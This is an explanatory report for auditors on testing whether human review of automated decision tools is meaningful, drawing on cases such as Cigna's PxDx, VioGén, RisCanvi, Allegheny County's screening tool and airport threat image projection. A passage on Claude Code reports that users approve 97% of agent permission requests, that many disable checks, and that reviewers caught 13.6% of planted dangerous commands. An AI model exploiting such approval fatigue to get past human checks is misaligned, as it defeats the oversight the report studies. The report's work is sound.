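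In *Felberbaum v. Mandarich Law Group, LLP* (2023), a law firm won outright in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, although its lawyer may have spent less than a minute on the account before approving a collection letter. The court had never set a minimum time, and it considers what information the lawyer reviewed, how long the review took and whether the lawyer exercised legal judgement. The lawyer had sworn a statement listing the documents he read and the conclusions he drew, and the plaintiff's evidence of speed and automation did not refute it. The ruling is not binding precedent. An auditor should be more cautious than the court about such a statement, because the lawyer made it while his firm was defending a lawsuit. A log of the documents he opened would have been a useful check.

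In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co., L.P.A.* (Nugent, 2018), a law firm had sent 4.2 million letters from templates without requiring a lawyer to review each account first, so a lawyer could have spent no time on an individual account. The judge still found the firm's lawyers meaningfully involved in debt collection, because they had written the templates, designed the automated checks and supervised the staff. This reasoning would not help the benefits office under the ICO's draft guidance, which does not count design work as human involvement.

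### The 1.2-second average at Cigna

In March 2023, the US news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, software used by the health insurer Cigna. It compares a patient's diagnosis with the test or treatment and flags mismatches for denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors had used it to deny over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees described doctors signing denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said submitting 50 denials took ten seconds.

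An average time per claim across a batch is harder to interpret than the time spent on a single claim. If a doctor spends a minute on a batch of 50 claims and then clicks once, the average is 1.2 seconds per claim. The doctor might have looked closely at one claim and ignored the other 49, or glanced at the whole list.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It also denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them, but would not give details. By May 2025 it was defending a lawsuit over the system. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate without offering another. It said that its doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and that they can work efficiently because the policies already incorporate the medical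 evidence.

An internal spreadsheet listed 121,000 denials under one doctor in January and February 2022. Over 40 workdays of eight hours each, that allows at most 9.5 seconds per denial. This limit doesn't depend on the disputed average. If the count is right, the doctor can't have read patient records for most of these claims.

But nine seconds might be enough for a doctor to compare two codes with a written rule. Cigna's description of the review doesn't mention patient records, and much of the dispute is therefore about what the doctors were supposed to examine. Courthouse News reported that a judge let part of the lawsuit proceed because Cigna's requirements called for a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary. The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

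The times also don't show how many denials were wrong. The former executive who helped create PxDx told ProPublica that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. One patient challenged the denial of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although a test was the obvious way to find one. An outside reviewer then looked at the records and found the test necessary. The second doctor's letter referred to the patient's records, so a reviewer can open a file and still make a poor decision.

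### The capacity test

Without using software logs, an auditor can test whether the benefits office has enough staff to review its claims. Suppose its two caseworkers each work 1,600 hours a year and spend a quarter of that time reviewing claims. Together they have 800 hours for 10,000 claims, or 4.8 minutes per claim.

At 20 minutes each, the reviewers could properly read 2,400 of the 10,000 claims. The other 7,600 must have received a partial reading or none. Reading every claim would take 3,300 hours, slightly more than the reviewers would have even if they did nothing else.

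The conclusion depends on the 20-minute figure. The office might reply that nine claims in ten are simple and take three minutes, and the tenth takes 20. The average would then be 4.7 minutes, which would give the caseworkers just enough time. An auditor can check this against the time it took to read the sampled files properly. The auditor should also ask who decides that a claim is simple, because relying on the tool's own classification could hide the tool's errors.

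A yearly average can hide months when caseworkers had much less time for each claim. If one caseworker is on leave throughout March and nobody covers for them, the other has 2.4 minutes per claim. The auditor should therefore compare the rota with the number of claims month by month.

When several people handle a claim, the auditor needs to calculate the time available to each person separately. If the supervisor has 100 hours a year for sign-offs, that allows 36 seconds per claim. Adding this to the caseworker's 4.8 minutes would be misleading, because both people might skim the summary without either of them reading the file.

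The capacity test can show that the office could not have read all its claims, but not which ones it skipped. The logs can help identify those. An auditor might start by hand-checking refusals where the file was long and the review was short. The auditor can also compare review times across files. If caseworkers spend about 20 seconds on a claim whether it has two pages or forty, they probably aren't reading the long ones.

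### Why long times prove little

A long review time shows only that the caseworker could have read the file. If a caseworker opens a file, answers the phone for ten minutes and then approves the tool's recommendation, the log will show a ten-minute review. It will show the same if the caseworker spent the time reading the summary or fixing a frozen screen.

Time records become less reliable once staff know that managers use them as a target. If the office requires at least five minutes per claim, a caseworker with a backlog can open several files at once and return to them later. The average recorded time will rise even if nobody reads more. This is more likely if managers also reward the number of claims cleared, because leaving files open is the easiest way to meet both targets.

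Some of this shows up in the logs. Many reviews may end just after the five-minute mark, or one person may have six files open at once. The auditor can also compare the logs with the capacity calculation. If the log shows an average of 20 minutes per claim, caseworkers had files open for about 3,300 hours in total. Only 800 hours of staff time were available, so at least 2,500 of those hours must come from overlapping files or from time when nobody was reviewing claims.

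Software can pause the clock when the user stops typing or scrolling, but it may then miss minutes spent reading a long letter, and it can still count time when someone scrolls without reading. It is safer to set no minimum time and to rely instead on which documents the caseworker opened and the specific reason they recorded.

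## What agreement and override rates show

Time records can show that a caseworker had too little time to read a file, but not whether the review changed anything. To measure that, critics and defenders of human oversight usually cite the override rate, the share of all cases in which the reviewer departs from the system's output. This rate is easy to calculate from a log but hard to interpret.

### Published rates in Poland and Spain

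One of the lowest published override rates comes from the Polish tool that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Counsellors changed the tool's category in 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures reported by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Counsellors had to type a justification for each change, and the software warned them that it recorded every change. They were also short of time. In 2015, 69% of the interviews that fed the tool lasted four minutes or less.

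Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a category at least once. Both figures can be true because the first counts cases and the second counts people, but a reader who saw only the second might think overrides were common.

Counsellors could also influence the result before the tool produced it, because they asked the questions and ticked the preset answers, which the job seeker couldn't see. The list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor sometimes ticked "too much competition" for homeless people. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that many staff treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others adjusted the category to what the job seeker wanted. A counsellor who chooses answers to get a particular category doesn't need to override it. In the benefits office, an auditor could check for this by looking for claims that a caseworker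 scored several times with different data.

The Polish government withdrew the tool in 2019, after the country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. The risk level determines how much protection she receives. Officers are usually reported to leave the score unchanged about 95% of the time, but much of the evidence for this figure is old. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, takes it from Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Eticas, which had no access to the system's data, took it from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. Officials also gave a figure of about 95% in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times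 investigation. *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (Spain in English, 2025) reports that the government overhauled the programme in January 2025. All of these figures predate the overhaul, so they can't show how officers have used the system since.

Eticas also writes that 95% of police officers chose not to alter the score, which is different from saying that 95% of scores went unaltered. The Polish figures show how much the two percentages can differ.

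The rate also misses some disagreements. According to Martínez Cristóbal, officers can raise the risk level but never lower it, so when an officer thinks a score is too high, the log records agreement. Martínez Cristóbal concludes that officers' power to correct the system is marginal in practice. The 5% figure supports the narrower claim that officers rarely use that power, but it doesn't show whether they considered the other 95% of cases.

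A judicial review covered 98 killings of women whom police had assessed with VioGén, and the system had scored 55 of the women as negligible or low risk, The Star reports. An auditor would want to know in how many of those 55 cases the officer had raised the risk level, but that can't be worked out from the number of deaths or the override rate.

The agreement rate for RisCanvi, which assesses the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend or become violent, comes from an official's estimate. About 100 staff known as validators check the risk level that the algorithm produces. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes the head of the prison rehabilitation service as saying that the validators and the algorithm agree "in 95% of cases, if not more". RisCanvi and VioGén were both still in use in July 2026.

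### Approval rates for AI agents

The most recent field figure concerns software developers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic says most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but suspects that many users approve them by reflex. It calls this "approval fatigue" in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

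Readers can infer little about reflexive approval from the 97% figure alone. Comparing it with plan approvals is more useful. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do disagree with the agent when it asks them something else. But the gap could also arise because a plan involves more choices than a single command, or because users may reject a good plan just to refine it. A separate test, in which human reviewers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, provides stronger evidence.

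The approval rate also leaves out requests that users never see. By June 2026, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Similarly, if the benefits office let caseworkers switch off review for simple claims, an override rate based on the remaining claims would overstate how much human review took place.

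Anthropic used these findings to justify changing its own product. Since August 2026, an automated classifier has replaced most permission requests by default in new sessions on several plans. The company therefore had an interest in showing that human approval works poorly, while an agency that wants to keep its tool has the opposite interest.

### How the same rate can describe good and bad review

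Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers catch 40% of the tool's 500 wrong recommendations and wrongly change 1% of the 9,500 right ones. They override 200 wrong recommendations and 95 right ones, for an override rate of 2.95%. If they instead reversed 295 recommendations at random, they would have the same override rate but would catch only about 15 errors.

| How caseworkers choose their 295 overrides | Errors caught | Right recommendations changed | Wrong decisions after review |
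|---|---|---|---|
| They override only wrong recommendations | 295 | 0 | 205 |
| They catch 40% of errors and wrongly change 1% of the rest | 200 | 95 | 395 |
| They override at random | about 15 | about 280 | about 765 |

Without any review, the office would make 500 wrong decisions. The same override rate can therefore mean that caseworkers prevent more than half of these errors or that they considerably increase the number of errors.

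In general, the override rate is

*r* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false override rate, meaning the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. For the office, this gives 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0295. Even an auditor who knows the tool's error rate can't work out both *d* and *f* from one override rate.

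The auditor can, however, calculate the maximum possible detection rate. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of overrides they make, so the maximum is *r*/*e*. With 295 overrides and 500 errors, it is 59%. If the caseworkers had made only 50 overrides, they would have missed at least 90% of the errors. A low override rate is therefore strong evidence of poor detection if the auditor knows from another source that the tool makes many mistakes.

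Review can be poor even when overrides aren't rare, so a few overrides don't prove that it is careful. In *Bock v. Pressler*, the lawyer rejected 10 of 673 complaints on the day he spent four seconds on Bock's.

The auditor learns much more by deciding a sample of the overridden claims again than by counting them. In a random sample of 59 of the 295, the caseworkers who catch 40% of errors will have been right in about 40, and those who override at random in about three. Reading these files takes about 20 hours. The auditor can then estimate how many errors the caseworkers caught, but still needs to find out how many they missed among the 9,705 claims where they agreed with the tool.

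### When high agreement may mean an accurate tool

Reviewers may agree with a system because it is usually right. The benefits office's tool is wrong 5% of the time, so caseworkers who made no mistakes would still agree with it 95% of the time, the same agreement rate as for VioGén. If the supplier cut the tool's error rate to 1%, those caseworkers would agree with it 99% of the time. An auditor therefore can't treat a high agreement rate as evidence of rubber-stamping without knowing how often the tool is wrong.

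Counsellors changed fewer than one in 170 of the Polish tool's results. Yet in a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The justification, the warning and the short interviews are therefore more plausible reasons for the low rate than confidence in the tool. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology shape how frontline staff oversee it.

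The Catalan government puts RisCanvi's success rate at 75% to 80%, according to the newspaper Ara. If that means at least one risk level in five was wrong, validators who changed no more than 5% of the levels could have corrected at most a quarter of the errors. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit commissioned by the Catalan government, found that the full version of RisCanvi had rated 72% of the people who later reoffended violently below high risk. Its predictive performance was still comparable to that of similar tools abroad.

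But RisCanvi makes forecasts, so a prisoner it rates as low risk may reoffend even though nothing in the file pointed to it. No validator could have corrected that rating. A benefits claim is easier to judge because the file usually contains enough to show whether the claimant qualifies. For forecasts, an auditor should count a missed error only if the reviewer had information at the time that should have led to a different rating.

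The auditor must also check how the tool's accuracy was measured. Suppose the benefits supplier says its tool is 97% accurate because caseworkers confirmed 97% of its recommendations. If the caseworkers confirmed every recommendation without reading the claims, the tool would appear to be 100% accurate. Accuracy can help explain agreement only if it was measured without relying on the reviewers' decisions, for instance by reassessing a random sample of claims.

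### Comparing overrides across claims, months and caseworkers

Breaking the override rate down by score can show whether caseworkers disagree with the tool more often where it is weakest. Suppose 1,000 of the office's claims have borderline scores, and these include 300 of the 500 errors. Caseworkers who catch 40% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct decisions will override about 12.7% of the borderline claims and 1.9% of the others. If they override the same total number of claims at random, both rates will be about 2.95%.

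A caseworker could produce a sensible pattern without reading the file, by overriding some borderline claims just because the score is close to the cut-off. The auditor still needs to check whether the reasons on file refer to the claimant's documents. The score bands are most useful for finding a problem. If the tool is much less reliable on borderline claims and caseworkers override those claims no more often than the rest, the caseworkers probably aren't using the file to judge the recommendations.

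Monthly rates can reveal a lapse that the yearly rate hides. At 2.95%, the office would expect about 25 overrides in an ordinary month. If it records none in March, that is very unlikely to be chance, and the auditor should check what happened to the caseworkers' workload or the software that month.

The auditor should also calculate a rate for each person. Suppose the office assigns 5,000 claims at random to each of its two caseworkers, and one makes 290 overrides while the other makes five. Each has received about 250 wrong recommendations, so the caseworker with five overrides caught at most about 2% of them. Without random assignment, one caseworker might have handled all the difficult claims, which could explain the difference between their rates.

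When a supervisor can restore the tool's recommendation after a caseworker overrides it, the auditor needs separate override rates for the caseworkers' decisions and for the letters the office sends.

### Before and after the tool in Allegheny County

Comparing decisions made before and after a tool was introduced can show how much it influences people. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to send for investigation. The tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be placed outside the home is high enough, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

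De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined decisions from January 2015 to December 2017. They left out reports on which the worker made no decision, including those the law required the county to investigate. They calculated the scores the tool would have given earlier reports so they could compare similar cases before and after its introduction.

The tool changed which families workers investigated. Among reports that met its threshold for a mandatory label, the share sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%, while workers sent fewer low- and moderate-risk reports. The overall share stayed at around 45%, probably because the agency investigated as many reports as it had the resources for. An auditor who looked only at the overall share might have concluded that the tool had no effect.

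The benefits office could do the same by running its tool on claims from the year before it bought the tool. If caseworkers who had never seen a score agreed with the tool on 88% of those claims, and they now agree on 97%, the increase suggests that the tool influences them. That influence could be good or bad, since some of the new agreement may come from caseworkers correcting their own mistakes. The auditor also has to rule out other changes, such as new benefit rules or a different mix of claims. In Allegheny, the researchers saw no change in policy or in the kinds of calls that would explain the sudden shift.

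### What happened when the Allegheny tool failed

A technical fault outside the researchers' control then created groups they could compare, which is called a natural experiment. The tool's database queries sometimes wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. Most of these scores were close to the correct ones. The county was open about the fault and has since fixed it.

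Workers treated reports with the same displayed score differently, so they were not following the tool blindly. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports, but for only 15% of the others. This suggests that the hotline workers had noticed signs of risk that the displayed scores did not reflect.

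Workers also overrode some of the wrong labels. Of all reports labelled mandatory, they sent 66% for investigation, but they sent only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong labels, even though each override required a supervisor's approval. The 43% doesn't measure how often workers detected an error, because a family could need an investigation for reasons other than its score. Even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction, so some reports that lost their mandatory label when the scores were corrected may still have involved a child in danger.

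The shift after August 2016 is hard to explain if the workers ignored the tool, and their response to the faulty scores is hard to explain if they just obeyed it.

Workers were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. For scores that were too high, De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only in the highest band. They also cite research on Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to go along with ones that were too low for violent offences. An auditor should therefore examine errors in each direction separately. Caseworkers who correct wrongly refused benefits claims may still miss wrongly approved ones, or the reverse.

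The Allegheny workers had advantages that many reviewers lack. They could hear or read the allegation and look up the original records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers believe this helped, but couldn't test it. They also leave open whether workers hired later would do as well. An auditor could investigate this by comparing staff who joined before and after a tool was introduced.

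Other organisations can use their own software failures to learn how well their review catches errors. Suppose an update makes the benefits tool ignore disability status for two weeks in June, and it wrongly recommends refusing 60 claims. If caseworkers corrected 40 of these at the time, their review worked fairly well against that kind of error, but if they corrected only two, it hardly worked. The auditor can count these corrections only if the office stored the recommendation each caseworker saw. If the supplier overwrote the faulty recommendations when it fixed the problem, the log may show caseworkers disagreeing with recommendations they never received.

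How often caseworkers catch one failure is weak evidence of how often they catch others. A missing field that affects dozens of claims may be easier to spot than a single misread letter, and caseworkers may have heard about it from colleagues. An auditor who can't find a suitable failure can plant errors and measure how often caseworkers catch them.

### Whose cases reviewers override

An average rate can also hide differences in how reviewers treat groups of people. A 2019 study by Alex Albright, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more often. Both patterns widened the racial gap in incarceration after the tool was introduced, even though the judges were using the discretion that human oversight depends on.

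The Allegheny researchers did not find a comparable problem. After the tool arrived, workers investigated more high-scoring reports about both Black and white children, and the increase was slightly larger for white children. Neighbourhood poverty made no clear difference to how often they investigated such reports. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) later found that racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller in the workers' decisions than they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone.

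In the benefits office, override rates alone would not prove whether caseworkers treated two groups fairly, because the tool might make more mistakes about one of them. Caseworkers might then have good reason to override it more often for that group. If the tool was wrong twice as often about disabled claimants and caseworkers overrode it equally often for everyone, they might be leaving many more disabled claimants with a wrong decision. The auditor should compare how many errors caseworkers caught and missed in each group, and whether their overrides helped or harmed the claimant.

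### Why successful appeals are a biased measure

Appeals provide only a limited independent check, even though someone outside the decision chain looks at the claim again. Few people appeal, and those who do differ from the rest. They may have a stronger case, more money at stake, or an adviser who knows the rules. People whom the office wrongly paid have no reason to appeal.

Suppose the office refuses 2,000 claims a year, 250 of them wrongly. Fifty claimants appeal and 40 win. The office's critics could say that 80% of its refusals are wrong when someone checks them, and the office could reply that only 2% of its refusals were overturned. The true error rate is 12.5%. Both sides' arithmetic is correct, but both use the appealed refusals to judge all of them.

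An appeal can succeed even if the caseworker missed nothing. The claimant may have sent a new doctor's letter with the appeal, or the appeal body may have taken a different view of a rule that leaves room for judgement. An appeal can also fail despite a caseworker's mistake, if the person deciding it sees the same incomplete summary as the caseworker.

A lack of successful appeals isn't evidence that reviewers are right when people can't appeal in any useful way. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that Polish job seekers had no procedure for appealing their category, and some didn't know which one they were in. According to AlgorithmWatch, prisoners in Catalonia would find it very difficult to challenge a RisCanvi result because judges regard the prison administration as the real decision-maker.

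Appeals are more useful for finding faults than for measuring how common they are. If 12 of the office's 40 successful appeals involve documents that the language model left out of its summary, the auditor has found a fault worth looking for in other files. To learn how common it is, the auditor should re-perform a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

### The danger of an override quota

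A manager who worries about rubber-stamping might require caseworkers to override 5% of recommendations because the tool is wrong 5% of the time. Caseworkers who now make 295 overrides would need 205 more. They have already changed the recommendations they thought were wrong, so they might choose the extra ones almost at random. If so, they would on average catch about six more errors and change about 199 correct recommendations. The office would end the year with about 588 wrong decisions, compared with 395 without the requirement and 500 with no human review.

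Caseworkers would probably look for harmless ways to meet the quota, such as changing a payment by a few pounds. This would harm claimants less, but it would make the override log almost useless to an auditor. Under a maximum override rate, a caseworker who reached the limit in November would have to let later errors through.

Managers can still set a range for the override rate and investigate when the rate falls outside it. If the rate drops to zero one month or doubles after a software update, somebody should read a sample of the claims before deciding whether the caseworkers or the tool need correcting. Staying within the range should not count towards anyone's appraisal, or caseworkers will have a reason to do so whatever the files contain.

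## What planted errors and experiments show

To measure how many of the tool's mistakes caseworkers catch, an auditor needs claims with known right answers. A random sample contains few wrong recommendations, so it is quicker to plant errors. The auditor adds test cases with recommendations known to be wrong to the caseworkers' normal work.

### How a planted-error test works

The auditor first chooses errors that the tool could really make. Past appeals and faults reported by the supplier are good sources. For example, the generated summary in one test claim might leave out a doctor's letter, while in another the tool might have used income from the wrong month. Some errors should lead to a wrong payment and others to a wrong refusal, because caseworkers may be good at catching only one kind. The errors should also vary in difficulty, since almost any caseworker would seem careful on a test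 with only obvious errors.

The auditor then hides the test claims in the ordinary queue, each with a complete file and a plausible score. The claims should be spread across busy and quiet months and arrive a few at a time, because many unusual claims on one day would give the test away.

The claimants should be fictional, so that no real person suffers if a caseworker misses an error. Each test claim needs a hidden mark that stops the software from sending a letter or a payment. The office should also keep these claims out of its statistics and any data the supplier uses to improve the tool. Keeping deliberate errors out of live work, as AESIA recommends, would be safer, but caseworkers in a separate test environment know they are being tested.

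Before the test, the auditor decides what counts as a catch. For example, a caseworker has caught the error only if they pay the claim because of the omitted doctor's letter, not for an unrelated reason. The auditor should score each person in the decision chain separately. If caseworkers correct 12 errors and the supervisor restores the tool's recommendation in three of those claims, the office has caught nine. The test also needs control claims, on which the recommendation is right, because a caseworker who objected to everything would catch every planted error.

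Suppose the caseworkers catch 12 of 30 planted errors, a detection rate of 40% with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 58%. If the planted errors resemble the 500 real errors the tool makes each year, the caseworkers catch about 125 to 290 of those. This result is enough to reject a claim that they catch 80%, but it leaves open whether they catch more than half. If they caught 48 of 120, the interval would narrow to about 32% to 49%.

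Small tests are even less informative about individuals. If one caseworker catches 8 of 15 errors and another catches 4 of 15, chance alone could explain the gap. Two equally good caseworkers who caught 12 of the 30 between them would differ by at least that much about one time in four.

The ICO describes its "mystery shopping" option as providing deliberately misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI". Read literally, this tests whether reviewers who object to an output stand by their objection. An organisation would still need to plant errors to find out whether reviewers notice wrong outputs.

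### False threats in airport baggage

Airport security has long used planted errors. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the principle to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection. By 2000, the US Federal Aviation Administration was planning to test whether false threats were as realistic as actual ones (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000, *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*).

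In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns immediately whether the software put it there. If it did, the screener inspects the bag again without the false image. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

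Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They tested how consistently the scores measured each screener by splitting that person's results into two halves and comparing them. Reliability runs from 0, where scores are random, to 1. On average, a screener needed to see 125 planted images for a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups, and 214 for 0.8, the recommended minimum when a score has consequences for an individual. The number of images needed rose over time, probably because more screeners scored near the maximum and the test could no longer distinguish between them.

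The researchers also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had about 1.5 times the odds of finding it, roughly the difference between finding 79% and 85%. The planted images therefore measure a relevant skill. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the smuggled items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener catches 90% of real threats.

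If the same numbers applied to the benefits office, its two caseworkers would need to be tested on a total of 428 planted errors before managers could fairly use the scores to make a decision about either of them. Reviewing the claims with these errors would take 143 hours, and adding them would nearly double the number of wrong recommendations in the queue. An office of this size should use a planted test to judge its review process as a whole.

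The airport data also had no usable count of false alarms. The system counted the ordinary bags that screeners stopped, but they stopped many of those for other reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid. Without a count of false alarms, an auditor can't tell a perceptive screener from one who just stops a lot of bags.

### Ability and readiness to object

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a reviewer's sensitivity, which is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is a general readiness to object whatever the output. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

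The formulas use the detection rate and the false override rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives them for people who check AI-assisted work:

sensitivity (*d′*) = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false override rate)

criterion (*c*) = −½ × [*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false override rate)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For 50% it is 0, for 40% it is −0.25 and for 1% it is −2.33. A sensitivity of 0 means the reviewer can't tell right outputs from wrong ones at all. A high criterion means the reviewer objects only on strong evidence.

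If the benefits office's caseworkers catch 40% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct recommendations, their sensitivity is about 2.1 and their criterion about 1.3. The table compares these caseworkers with three other teams.

| Team | Detection rate | False override rate | Sensitivity | Criterion | Wrong decisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current caseworkers | 40% | 1% | 2.1 | 1.3 | 395 |
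| Equally able, but objects more readily | 80% | 11% | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1,145 |
| Objects at random | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.3 | 4,100 |
| More able | 80% | 1% | 3.2 | 0.7 | 195 |

A test with only planted errors would rank the second team equal to the fourth. In practice, the second team would give the office more than twice as many wrong decisions as if nobody had reviewed the claims, because even a low rate of wrong changes adds up across 9,500 correct recommendations. Its readiness to object might still suit some work. Compared with the current caseworkers, it catches 200 more errors and makes 950 more wrong changes, which would be worthwhile if missing an error did at least five times as much harm as making a wrong change.

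Small tests often produce rates of 0% or 100%, for which *z* is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of test claims. Suppose the caseworkers catch 12 of 30 planted errors and wrongly change none of 60 control claims. The corrected rates are 40.3% and 0.8%, which give a sensitivity of about 2.2. But zero wrong changes in 60 claims is also compatible with a false override rate of almost 5%, which would lower the sensitivity to about 1.4. Reporting the sensitivity without this range would overstate the test's precision.

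The distinction affects what the office should do about a poor result. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses it to analyse several experimental datasets on people who received AI advice. In one, on detecting deception, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people only 51%, so people could have done much better by accepting more advice. In another, people's readiness to accept advice was already close to neutral, so they could improve mainly by getting better at telling good advice from bad. In the benefits office, training might address low sensitivity, but a high criterion could come from a supervisor who questions every override.

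Two tools can also lead to equally good decisions overall but different kinds of mistakes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps an analyst assess a hypothesis. Overall performance was the same, but analysts required different amounts of evidence with each kind of AI, which changed the errors they made. An auditor who compared only the total number of wrong decisions would miss a shift from wrongful payments to wrongful refusals.

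### Why people miss rarer errors more often

People are more likely to miss things they rarely encounter. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. They also decide faster that nothing is there and raise fewer false alarms. In signal detection terms, their criterion rises, meaning they need stronger evidence before they report a target.

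This matters for the office because benefits tools will presumably improve. Suppose the supplier cuts the tool's error rate from 5% to 1%. The caseworkers can still tell right recommendations from wrong ones as well as before, with a sensitivity of about 2.1, but they object less often. Their false override rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, and their detection rate falls from 40% to about 21%. They catch 21 of the year's 100 errors and wrongly change about 20 right recommendations, so the office makes 99 wrong decisions, compared with 100 with no review.

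Objecting less was sensible, and doesn't necessarily mean the caseworkers have become lazy. If they had kept objecting as readily as before, they would have caught 40 errors but wrongly changed 99 correct recommendations, leaving the office with 159 wrong decisions. To improve much on the better tool, they would have to get better at telling its rare errors from its correct answers. A detection rate measured before an upgrade is therefore a poor guide to the review afterwards, and the auditor should test again.

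Planted errors partly counteract the low-prevalence effect by making errors less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and told students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

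The improvement was mostly limited to the kind of target that the researchers planted. In a later experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and the extra displays contained one letter more often than the other. Students found the less frequently planted letter 69.9% of the time with the extra displays and 66.9% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Searching for Ts and Os is much simpler than reading a benefits file, but the result suggests that if the only errors the office planted were missing doctor's letters, its caseworkers might become good at noticing those and still overlook income from the wrong month.

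The auditor therefore has to choose between using planted errors to measure ordinary performance and using them to improve it. Planting a few each month gives a fairer measure because it barely changes how often caseworkers see an error. Planting many may improve performance, but the detection rate will then be valid only while the planting continues.

### Experiments on people who receive AI advice

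The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). In 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an addition task or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

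The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups:

- 460 decided without AI.
- 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI, which didn't use the applicants' gender or nationality.
- 477 received recommendations from a "generic" AI, which did use them, and which strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, even though the researchers had told them which kind they had and warned the third group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Without AI, they favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI, which also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

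The professionals often disagreed with the AI, however. Even when it rated the first applicant two grades higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Yet the AI's discrimination still affected the professionals' decisions, even though a high override rate would have looked to an auditor like evidence of independence.

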